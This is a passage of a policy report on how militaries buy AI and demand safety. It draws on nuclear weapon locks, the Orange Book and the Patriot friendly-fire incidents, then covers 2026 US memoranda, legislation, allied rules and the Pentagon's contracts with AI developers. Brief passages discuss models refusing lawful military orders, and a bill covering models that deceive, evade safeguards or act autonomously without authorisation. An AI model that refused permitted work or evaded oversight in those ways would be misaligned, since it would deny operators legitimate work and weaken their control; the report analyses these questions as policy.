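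Even when the Air Force received a safer bomb, it did not always use the safety feature. The B61-5, which reached production in late 1977, was the first weapon with most of the new protections. But the ageing F-4 fighters that would carry it could not send the distinctive signal in flight, so the Air Force had asked for a bypass switch on the bomb's casing. It then proposed that crews set the switch to "bypass" when they loaded the bomb and leave it there throughout the alert. Sandia objected that F-4s had suffered at least five faults in four years that could send stray voltage into a bomb, and that one of these faults had operated a safety component. A review still recommended approving the Air Force's rules.

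The last big dispute was over the SRAM-A, a nuclear missile that bombers carried on alert. The Air Force argued that it had improved its fire precautions and that the older weapons would soon leave service. Serious accidents had also become much rarer since it stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air in 1968. But a 1988 review led by Gordon Moe, a consultant, called the potential for an accident unacceptably high. The issue reached the energy secretary after Senator John Glenn happened to hear a briefing at Sandia in 1989. In spring 1990 the heads of the weapons laboratories told Congress about their concerns, and the *Washington Post* reported the dispute. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missiles off alert aircraft that June and made the removal permanent in December, 16 years after Fowler's letter.

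The officers who thought a lock might fail in wartime had much the same worry as a commander whose AI model might refuse an order. But unlike AI companies, Sandia had a recognised role in reviewing the safety rules. Its engineers could also inspect a switch separately from the rest of the bomb, whereas a language model has no separate part that contains its tendency to refuse. The nuclear case is therefore a better guide to controllability than to alignment training.

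### The Orange Book

The Pentagon bought computers from companies that had many other customers, as it does with AI now. Security became an urgent problem in the late 1960s, when several people could begin using one machine at the same time. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes a 1972 Air Force panel which concluded that no existing system could safely hold secrets that some of its users were not cleared to see. Teams hired to break into such systems had always succeeded. The panel estimated that working around the problem cost the Air Force $100 million a year.

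At first, the Pentagon paid research contractors to build secure systems. In the late 1970s Steve Walker, an official in the defense secretary's office, promoted a different strategy, in which the government would publish criteria, companies would design their own products to meet them, and government evaluators would rate the results. The National Security Agency, which protects classified communications, housed the new evaluation centre from 1981. The centre's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* came out in 1983 and became known as the Orange Book.

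*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) gives yearly figures that add up to 76 completed evaluations. Some products are counted more than once because companies submitted several versions.

| Rating | What it broadly required | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---:|
| D | Nothing beyond minimal protection | None listed |
| C1 | Users can control access to their own files | 1 |
| C2 | Tighter access controls and a log of activity | 32 |
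| B1 | Security labels, such as "secret", that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | Formal proof that the design fits the model | 4 |

Evaluation staff expected companies to start at C2 and move up as demand grew, and they called B1 "training wheels". But by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher, and about four fifths of all evaluations up to 1998 were at C2 or B1.

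Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to reach A1, sold fewer than 30 copies. When the company considered a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would expand the market by at most 5 percent compared with B3, so Honeywell aimed for B3. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) started planning an A1 system in 1981 and was testing it with customers by late 1989, but cancelled it in 1990. Steven Lipner, who writes about the weak market, was the manager responsible for that decision. DEC's system ran on ageing hardware and lacked support for Ethernet, the standard way of networking computers. It was also built for many users to share one machine, while customers were moving to individual workstations.

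Slow evaluation made this worse. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. Products that took this long were likely to be expensive and outdated, which deterred buyers, and low sales pushed prices up further. The government also restricted exports of the most secure systems, and DEC expected to lose customers even among close NATO allies.

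Government buyers did not consistently support the market they had asked for. One of MacKenzie and Pottinger's interviewees recalled that requests for proposals would imply strong security requirements, "and then they would be waived, watered down". Buyers sometimes had good reason to hesitate. A Navy experiment found that email under the Orange Book's preferred security model was almost unusable when messages had different levels of classification. Banks cared more about stopping people from altering data than from reading it, and they had no use for the military's clearance system.

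Suppliers also complained that the requirements changed. Early drafts of the criteria had listed an IBM security product as an example of C2, but evaluators rated it only C1, apparently because it did not ensure that new files were free of data from deleted ones. Evaluators later demanded design documents that the criteria did not clearly require at the lower levels. Companies wrote these documents to satisfy the evaluators, but their own programmers did not use them.

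The government had more success when its requirements were less demanding. A 1987 policy, promoted with the slogan "C2 by '92", directed agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems. Most large vendors had their standard operating systems rated, and it became hard for an agency to buy one without the rating. The features that C2 required are now common, though Lipner is unsure whether vendors would have added them anyway.

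A rating did not guarantee security either. By the late 1990s, independent researchers were finding as many problems in rated products as in unrated ones, according to Lipner. In 2014 the scheme's American successor decided that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost. Lipner thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good, partly because it diverted security researchers into dead ends. Marvin Schaefer, who contributed to the Orange Book, notes in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the book's ratings were explicitly for standalone computers, which became a serious limitation as networks spread.

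The Orange Book is probably the closest precedent for buying AI, because AI suppliers also replace their products faster than a slow evaluation can finish. It provided the measurement that the multitask model requires, but too few buyers paid for the security it measured. Measurement would be harder for AI buyers, because evaluators in the 1980s could state precisely which users should be able to read which files, while nobody has an equally precise definition of good behaviour for a general-purpose language model.

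### Patriot in 2003

The Army wanted Patriot to detect and destroy incoming missiles, a task that leaves its operators little time to check the computer's output. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot apparently shot down nine ballistic missiles. Fox News reported that it also shot down a British Tornado and an American fighter, killing three aircrew, and mistakenly tracked a second American fighter, which bombed a Patriot radar in response.

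The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the Patriot system classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew believed they were under attack and fired.

British and American investigators agreed on that sequence but emphasised different causes. The American investigators blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly. They found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed procedures, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a military news release. In Parliament, the British minister Ivor Caplin (2004) also mentioned the transponder but said there was no single cause. The British inquiry listed Patriot's criteria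 for classifying targets, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training among the main factors, as FlightGlobal (2004) reported. Each government had some interest in stressing the other's equipment. If the Patriot crew did follow procedures, those procedures were unsafe.

FlightGlobal also reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode" because of a problem with its communications equipment. This seems to mean it was operating apart from other units, so its crew had less information to check the computer's classification against.

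A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defense secretary, examined all three incidents. Its full report is classified. In a published summary, it called Patriot a substantial success but found that the system had too much autonomy and that operators should have played a bigger part in choosing targets. SpaceNews also reported that the task force found that the equipment for telling friend from foe performed poorly and that Patriot could not combine its radar data with data from other sensors.

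The Pentagon knew about the identification problem before the war. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the board called the problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that it had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. The danger fell largely on pilots from other services and from Britain, while the Army, which operated Patriot, worried most about missiles getting through, which complicates Horowitz's argument from self-preservation.

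What changed afterwards is less clear. In its report for 2005, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, said that a proper evaluation of a Patriot battalion required simulators that presented it with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. A test with only enemy missiles cannot show how often a system attacks its own side. The Army was still upgrading the software years later, and one operational test of the software ran from May 2012 to January 2013, according to a later DOT&E report. Neither report establishes that the Army solved the identification problem.

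Patriot's software followed rules engineers had written, whereas many newer AI systems learn from examples and can fail in less predictable ways. But operators of both have little time and incomplete information when deciding whether to believe a classification on a screen, so they are prone to automation bias.

### Who pushed for safety and who paid

The strongest pressure for safety usually came from people who did not operate the equipment. Sandia's engineers, members of Congress and a few senior officials pressed for safer nuclear weapons, and computer security specialists pressed for the Orange Book. The clearest public criticism of Patriot came from an advisory board and from an ally that had lost two airmen.

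The government did not always wait for an accident before seeking safer technology. It paid for coded locks because it feared someone might seize or misuse a weapon, and it wrote the Orange Book after friendly testers had broken into its computers. But the accidents at Palomares and Thule came before the tougher nuclear standard, and three aircrew died before the Pentagon's advisers publicly criticised Patriot's autonomy. Who paid also varied. Civilian agencies bore most of the cost of nuclear safety devices, while Honeywell and DEC spent money on secure computers that few customers bought.

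Buyers were most likely to abandon a requirement when it interfered with operations or kept them from getting newer equipment. The Air Force bypassed a safety switch it had paid nothing to develop, and agencies waived security requirements they had written. Buyers more readily accepted safeguards that were built into a new product and required little effort from users, as with C2 operating systems and most new nuclear weapons. They accepted safeguards on older nuclear weapons only after the defense secretary ordered it.

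## What do defence ministries say they want from AI suppliers?

Governments that publish rules on military AI usually ask for systems that work reliably and that people can control. The Pentagon asks for both, but since January 2026 it has also told its buyers to get the newest models within weeks and to insist on contracts that allow every lawful use. None of the governments discussed here asks a supplier to decide which military tasks a model should decline.

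How seriously a supplier has to take a demand depends on the kind of document it appears in. A statute binds a ministry until the legislature changes it. A directive or presidential memorandum binds officials, but their superiors can often waive or replace it, and a statement of principles may bind nobody. Few of these documents impose duties on companies directly. They affect a company when an official copies a requirement into a contract, or when testers reject a product that doesn't meet one.

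### The 2020 principles and Directive 3000.09

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A reliable system needed well-defined uses, and the department was to test its safety and security for those uses throughout its life. A governable, or controllable, system had to let people detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. The principles included no test that suppliers had to pass.

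Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, has more force. The Department of Defense issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Such a weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It must also work in realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. If it cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve the weapon twice, before formal development and again before troops receive it.

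A contractor whose weapon fails these reviews loses a sale, so the directive creates demand for reliability and controllability. But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the revision, pointed out that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", and that it exempted cyber weapons from the review. The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, required weapons programmes to follow the ethical principles and added a flowchart of the required approvals, but Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it imposed no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive did not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones, and urged the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers and be open about its reviews.

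The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. That is reasonable, since a crew facing an incoming missile has much less time to decide than one planning a raid, but it gives engineers little guidance on what to build. The article gives the example of a swarm of drones sent to attack a particular formation of tanks that scatters before they arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one.

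Vague categories also affect how companies describe their products. Just Security argues that contractors will use whatever terms win contracts. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly find, track and attack targets on their own, and the company has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. In 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision on each attack. The same drone could therefore fall into different categories depending on how a military used it.

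The directive regulates weapon systems, which is its main limitation for developers of language models. According to Just Security, it is unclear how the rules would apply to AI agents that gather information and propose courses of action to a commander. Claude's analytical role in Maven was closer to that of such an agent than to that of a drone choosing its own target. The most detailed American safety rules therefore apply least clearly to the products commercial AI developers mostly sell.

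The 2023 version was still in force in the summer of 2026, though President Trump had ordered the Pentagon to update it by early September.

### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set different priorities in an AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) sent to its senior leaders on 9 January 2026. He told them to make the armed forces "AI-first" and named seven projects to set the pace, including AI agents for battle management, faster AI-enabled simulation and GenAI.mil, a platform giving three million staff access to commercial models. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), told contractors that the strategy was one of three coordinated memoranda issued that day.

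Hegseth argues for speed because he sees military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future, and he expects AI to redefine military affairs over the next decade. He attributes the United States' lead to its private companies, computing power, capital markets and two decades of data from combat and intelligence operations. He argues that commercial models are improving so quickly that forces using versions "months or years old" would waste that lead. He blames old information technology and slow approvals for holding the department back, and wants officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, likewise said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* that speed "defines victory in the AI era".

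In a memorandum, Hegseth argued that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", and told the department to accept this. He did not define alignment or estimate either risk. Since the memorandum is about AI, he probably meant what AI researchers mean by the word, which is how well a model pursues the goals people intend. But officials also use it for agreement between offices, and the sentence comes from a paragraph about cycle times and adoption rates.

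If Hegseth did mean the behaviour of models, his claim is plausible for some uses and much less so for others. Delay leaves troops using older methods that also make mistakes. A model that summarises maintenance records could save a lot of work even if it sometimes gets one wrong. But the Patriot shootings in 2003 showed how quickly a wrong classification can kill friendly aircrew. Hegseth applied his claim to the whole department without distinguishing between these cases.

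The memorandum's passage on "Responsible AI" is short. Its heading promises "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth first rejects models with ideological "tuning" that keeps them from giving "objectively truthful responses". He then writes that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Two orders follow:

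- The Pentagon's AI office must create benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, to serve as a primary procurement criterion.
- The under secretary for acquisition must put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services, within 180 days, or by 8 July 2026.

The demand for truthful answers could encourage reliability, since slanted answers make for poor analysis. Whether it does depends on what the benchmarks measure, and Hegseth tied the demand to ideology rather than to errors in military work. The passage does not mention switching a system off, detecting unintended behaviour or keeping a system within the uses it was tested for, all of which the 2020 principles had covered. He did not repeal those principles or Directive 3000.09, but he ordered the AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum.

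A reasonable argument for the "any lawful use" term is that a supplier writes its usage policy without knowing the missions, and may rule out something both legal and useful. Hegseth's constitutional objection to letting tech executives decide how the armed forces may fight is another argument for the term.

A use can be lawful and still be a bad idea for a particular model. The law of armed conflict governs what a force does, and a commander can have legal authority for a task that the model performs badly. Some usage policies exist for that reason, as with Anthropic's doubts about lethal autonomous warfare. The "any lawful use" term removes these limits along with any based on a company's moral views, so the government's own testers have to catch poor performance. Government lawyers also make the first judgement of what is lawful, often in secret, and courts may not review it for years.

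The order concerns contract terms, and Hegseth did not mention refusals trained into a model. A company could in principle sign the "any lawful use" term and still deliver a model that declines some lawful requests. Whether this breaches the contract would depend on its other wording. A buyer who wants no limits on lawful use will probably dislike both contractual limits and trained refusals, and it can choose another supplier without proving a breach. Anthropic refused to accept the term, which led to its dispute with the Pentagon.

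Other parts of the memorandum may influence suppliers as much as the passage on responsible AI. Hegseth directed the AI office to arrange for the latest models to reach troops within 30 days of public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion" too. That leaves little time to test a model that may behave differently from its predecessor, because security approval alone has been a major cause of delay. The Pentagon could meet the deadline safely if developers gave testers early access, but the memorandum does not require that.

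Hegseth also required the AI office to track how much people use each system and how it affects missions, and those figures will mainly decide which efforts keep their funding. He did not ask for an equivalent measure of errors or near misses. Under Holmström and Milgrom's model, suppliers would respond by shifting effort towards what the buyer measures and away from what it doesn't. Measuring mission impact could capture some failures, since a tool that keeps giving wrong answers should eventually look unhelpful, but it would probably miss rare ones.

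Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers", and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, but Hegseth did not say that the board could waive it, and the directive has its own waiver procedure. Still, the board's authority is a good reason for people who want lasting safety rules to ask Congress for them.

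Pentagon program managers must also buy systems with open, modular interfaces, so that another company can replace a component without the prime contractor's help. This gives the Pentagon more leverage over all suppliers and makes it easier to drop a model that is unreliable or comes with restrictions.

### The president's orders of June 2026

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump asked for more safety than Hegseth had, and for fewer supplier controls. The memorandum covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. Agencies must ensure that all the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and the memorandum defines each word. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness extends this to conditions the designers did not intend. Controllability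 is the ability to monitor and correct a system.

Steerability is the most interesting of the four qualities for AI developers. Trump defined it as "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" towards given objectives, which is close to what alignment training does. He also told agencies to prioritise research on all four qualities, in a way that respects constitutional protections. So the US government says it wants much of what alignment researchers work on. However, it wants models to follow its own objectives, and the memorandum includes no request for models that act on their developers' objections.

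The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system, disable it, degrade it or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Trump says troops need to know their tools will be available when they matter most, and that earlier administrations had created "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Any commander would worry about a supplier that could switch off a targeting system during a battle, whatever the supplier's motives. But the rule also means that a developer that discovers a dangerous fault must persuade officials to act before it can fix or suspend the model.

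Trump backed these policies by requiring agency heads, to the extent the law allows, to terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act inconsistently with them, even where the company is only a subcontractor. This would cover a developer whose model is built into another company's platform. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year for reasons such as operational need, and must report each one to the president's advisers within 30 days. Because the policies include reliability and controllability, an agency could in principle also terminate contracts with a company that kept delivering unreliable models. It would be easier to do this to a company that openly restricts its product, since unreliability has to be measured first.

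Trump gave the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI to White House and cyber officials for review. Good methods could address the lack of universal AI tests that federal standards officials described to GAO. The review takes place "prior to publication, where appropriate", so suppliers and the public may see only part of the methods.

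The memorandum prohibits developing or using AI for unlawful surveillance, censorship or ideological bias, and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for civil liberties. It creates no rights enforceable in court. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Trump also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the subject and its associated guidance, which had listed prohibited uses of AI. A supplier could have pointed to those government-set limits instead of writing its own.

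Three days earlier, Trump had signed a separate executive order on AI innovation and security. As background to the order, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes models that can find unknown software vulnerabilities and write working attacks with little human help. The order is mainly about security rather than how soldiers use AI.

### What Congress has required

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, and most federal AI legislation enacted since late 2022 has been part of one, according to Lawfare. The act for fiscal year 2026 became law in December 2025, a few weeks before Hegseth's memorandum, and his Barrier Removal Board cannot waive it.

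Section 1533 is the part that bears most directly on safety. It requires the Pentagon to set up a team, drawn from several offices, that will write mandatory rules for assessing AI models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* describes the main tasks:

- a standard framework for assessing the models the department already uses;
- guidance for evaluating models it may use in future;
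- levels of scrutiny that depend on the risk of each use;
- a process for reviewing and approving uses.

Matching the evidence required to the level of risk is a better design than one rule for the whole department, because a model that drafts memos does not need the same evidence as one that recommends targets. This design leaves the important choices to the Pentagon, including how much evidence is enough for each level of risk. The duties also fall on the department, so a supplier has to respond only if officials use an assessment to decide what to buy or make it a condition of the contract.

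The act also calls for physical and cybersecurity requirements in AI procurement. Americans for Responsible Innovation says these create "market incentives for vendors" to design secure products and to guard against model theft and poisoned training data. The group lobbied for the provision, so it has an interest in presenting it as a success, but its reasoning is sound because the military plainly wants security and a procurement rule applies to every bidder.

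The act also requires a new steering committee to develop policy on AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that approach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at virtually any mental task. The committee's work covers "evaluation, adoption, governance, and risk mitigation", according to bill text quoted by DefenseScoop (2025). The Institute for Law & AI counts the committee among the act's notable measures, along with a measure on waivers of the autonomous weapons policy.

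In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed going further in its draft of the next act. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, and take manual control if it failed. Systems would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The department would log failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in a central repository, and it could not use AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

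Suppliers' incentives are weakest for rare failures, which a log of near misses would make easier to measure. If officials consulted the log when awarding contracts, a company with a poor record might find it harder to win the next one. Requirements for manual control and targeting records are also specific enough to put in a contract. The draft does not provide for limits set by suppliers, and the committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

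The committee's language largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Republicans accepted it into the main text. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Mark Kelly, another Democrat, added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Members of both parties can evidently agree on keeping AI under human control. Protection against domestic surveillance seems to have been harder to agree on, since the Arms Control Association found the committee's text less specific on it than several Democrats' own bills.

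The House Armed Services Committee's draft had different priorities, with one section on a framework for deploying AI models rapidly and another on updating policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, which still had to pass Congress. Only the Senate safety rules that are in the final act will bind the Pentagon.

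Another bill before the U.S. Congress is closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers. It defines "materially concerning model behavior" to include deception, evasion of safeguards and unauthorised autonomous action that put the Pentagon's people or operations at significant risk. A military customer has reason to care about such behaviour, and no company's usage policy could protect it from that risk.

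### Britain, NATO and the European Union

Britain has one of the more detailed sets of rules. The Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It is a joint service publication, which means the ministry's staff and the armed forces must follow its instructions, though it is not a law. JSP 936 sets out working procedures for applying five ethical principles from 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. It covers an AI system from planning to disposal and makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the organisation.

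Britain's defence ministry wants AI it can depend on. Its project teams need evidence that a system is safe, and much of that evidence has to come from the company that built the system. This creates commercial demand for assurance if the teams require it in contracts and reject bidders who cannot supply it. Since the ministry also checks its own compliance, a team under pressure to deliver could accept weak evidence.

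British government policy sets some limits on military use of AI. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and the government has promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control. Ministers can change these policies, but while they are in force, a supplier that wants the same limits does not have to negotiate its own contract clause.

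NATO's members agreed six principles in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles closely resemble the Pentagon's list from 2020 and are just as general. NATO later created a review board to help members apply them, but the board cannot make a member's defence ministry reject a product.

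NATO also buys some systems itself. In 2025 it acquired a version of Maven from Palantir, and its announcement emphasised that the purchase had taken only six months from stating the requirement, though a fast purchase can still be a careful one.

The European Union has the strictest general AI law of these buyers, but Article 2 of the AI Act excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them. The legislators reasoned that national security is the responsibility of member states, and that international law is the better framework for military force. The act therefore does not require a company selling a targeting system to a European army to provide the risk management, record keeping or human oversight required for high-risk civilian products.

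The act exempts military systems only if they are exclusively for military purposes. It still covers systems sold for both civilian and military purposes, and military systems that somebody later uses for civilian work. A developer that sells one general-purpose model to everyone must also meet the act's rules on such models because it has civilian customers. European armies may therefore benefit from some safety work they did not ask for, though the benefit shrinks if the developer retrains the model for military use.

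The European Defence Fund, through which the EU pays for joint research and development, cannot support lethal autonomous weapons that give people no meaningful control over decisions to strike humans. The rule shapes what companies build by withholding money at the research stage. It has no effect on weapons that member states pay for themselves.

### Chinese military tenders

China publishes less about its internal rules, so researchers have looked at what its armed forces buy. CSET studied nearly 350 AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. The buyers wanted AI for intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition in autonomous vehicles. Many of the suppliers were private technology companies founded since 2010, so China faces some of the same questions about commercial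 suppliers as the United States.

These records mostly show which capabilities the army wanted. They are weak evidence that it neglects safety, because short public notices may leave out technical requirements and the most sensitive contracts are secret. Chinese officers do seem to worry about reliability. A later CSET study of dozens of Chinese journal articles found that defence experts doubted whether current AI was trustworthy enough for combat. China has also told the United Nations in a diplomatic paper that weapons should remain under human control, but the paper does not bind companies bidding for contracts.

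There is little public evidence that Chinese suppliers set their own limits on military use. A private company in China would struggle to refuse the army on principle, so the lack of open disputes does not show that everyone agrees.

### Who asks for what, and who checks

| Document | Force | Reliability | Controllability | Limits on use | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Binds officials; waivers possible | Yes | Yes | Some, set by government | Military testers and senior officials |
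| US memorandum, January 2026 | Binds officials; suppliers through contracts | Partly, as "objectivity" | No specific demand | Rejects suppliers' limits on lawful use | Pentagon AI and acquisition offices |
| US NSPM-11, June 2026 | Binds agencies | Yes | Yes, in government hands | Bars unlawful surveillance and censorship | Agencies, with White House oversight |
| US 2026 act, section 1533 | Statute | Through assessments | Depends on the framework | Approval of each use | Pentagon team |
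| UK JSP 936 | Binds ministry staff | Yes | Yes | Set by government policy | The ministry |
| NATO principles | Political commitment | Yes | Yes | Lawful use | Mostly member states |
| EU AI Act | Law, but excludes military systems | No | No | No | Nobody, for purely military systems |
| Chinese tenders | Bind the winning bidder | Little public evidence | Little public evidence | Little public evidence | Presumably the military |

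In most of these cases, the organisation that checks a system is part of the one that wants to use it. The US operational test office is a partial exception, because it reports to the defense secretary and Congress rather than to the service buying the weapon. The Senate's draft would make that office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work as expected. In the same year, the Pentagon requested a budget that would cut the office's funding by two thirds.

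## What do military AI contracts and test budgets pay for?

Under Pentagon policy, military AI should work reliably and stay under human control. The Pentagon's contracts with AI developers pay mostly for models adapted to military work and for the developers' advice. The developers must also do some testing and risk forecasting, but the public parts of the contracts set no minimum level of safety for the models.

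### The July 2025 agreements

Most of what outsiders know about these contracts comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages that the news site obtained about the Pentagon's two-year agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It calls many of the documents heavily redacted but does not say how much the government redacted. Later versions of the agreements added deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The Intercept has disputes with both sides, since it campaigns against the Trump administration and is suing OpenAI over copyright.

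Each agreement has a ceiling of $200 million, but the Pentagon committed only about 1 percent of that at the start. A Department of War notice gives the initial sum for Google as $1,999,998. HigherGov, a website that compiles federal contract data, lists almost the same amount for OpenAI and Anthropic. As Breaking Defense (2025) pointed out, the four companies would share $800 million only if the Pentagon took up every option to order more work. The Pentagon later extended OpenAI's agreement by a year, to June 2027, but the record at the end of March 2026 still showed only about $2 million.

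The Pentagon also buys access to models through cloud and software companies, so these records do not include everything the developers earn from it. Still, $2 million is very little for companies of this size, and the prospect of later sales was probably a stronger incentive than the agreements.

The Pentagon pays a fixed amount under these agreements, so a company that does more testing than it promised pays for the extra testing itself and recovers that money only if the testing helps it win later work. The Pentagon's money comes from the "research, development, test and evaluation" budget category, which covers all kinds of development, so the label does not show how much went to testing.

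In return, the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, said it wanted "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. The prototypes became the basis for tools that the military now uses on classified networks. The parties would therefore have had to add any safety requirement missing from the 2025 agreements through a later amendment.

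All four agreements also have an "information sharing" provision. The Pentagon may brief the companies on missions and threats and give them benchmark datasets (collections of test problems) for military tasks. The companies brief the Pentagon on how well their models perform and comment on its AI strategy. Their engineers and policy experts take part in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations. Google also agreed to lead seminars on "responsible AI" and to report on how adversaries use AI.

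The benchmark datasets could be the most useful part for safety. Developers usually know little about military missions, and realistic problems can help them find where their models fail before troops use the models. A developer could also train its model on those problems, deliberately or by accident, and the model would then do better on the benchmark than on new work. The Pentagon can guard against this by withholding some test problems, but it is unclear from the passages The Intercept quotes whether it does.

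The agreements also require "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies predict dangers their upcoming models might pose. The Pentagon wants these forecasts "to avoid strategic surprise" and to reduce the risks. The requirement gives a supplier some reason to look for problems, whereas the government contractor defence only requires it to disclose dangers it already knows about. But forecasts about upcoming models are a poor substitute for evidence about the model being delivered.

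Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts so far had offered little evidence. She thinks the forecasts emphasise risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race, and wants independent assessors to do the forecasting. Developers do have a conflict of interest, but outsiders can't easily predict what a developer's unreleased models will do, so the Pentagon could use both the developer's forecast and an outside test.

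When Anthropic announced its agreement, it presented its safety work as a selling point, saying that rigorous safety testing and strict usage policies made Claude "uniquely suited" to sensitive national security work. It also promised prototypes fine-tuned on Pentagon data and planned to work with defence experts on how adversaries might misuse AI. The Pentagon signed similar agreements with three competitors, with the same price and length, so the announcement is better evidence of what Anthropic thought would appeal to the Pentagon than of what the Pentagon paid extra for.

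The information exchanged does not seem to have covered what happens in combat. The items The Intercept quotes do not include reports of errors in the field, and a developer can't correct a failure in its model without being told about it. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used the company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know.

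### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

One document in the release, version P00003 of OpenAI's agreement, expanded the 2025 deal and addressed how often a model should decline military requests. Its deliverables include "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for national security problems. It defines Mission Models as models that OpenAI designs for national security uses and that "have minimal refusal rates".

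Whether OpenAI ever agreed to those words is in dispute. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) gives the sequence of events:

1. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts and told the Pentagon to leave out drafts. None of the documents it received bore a draft marking.
2. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version P00003.
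3. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed and executed version.
4. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told it to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.
5. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested that the document might be a draft but said he was unsure. He promised a full explanation and then stopped replying.
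6. Days later the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, without giving a definite date.

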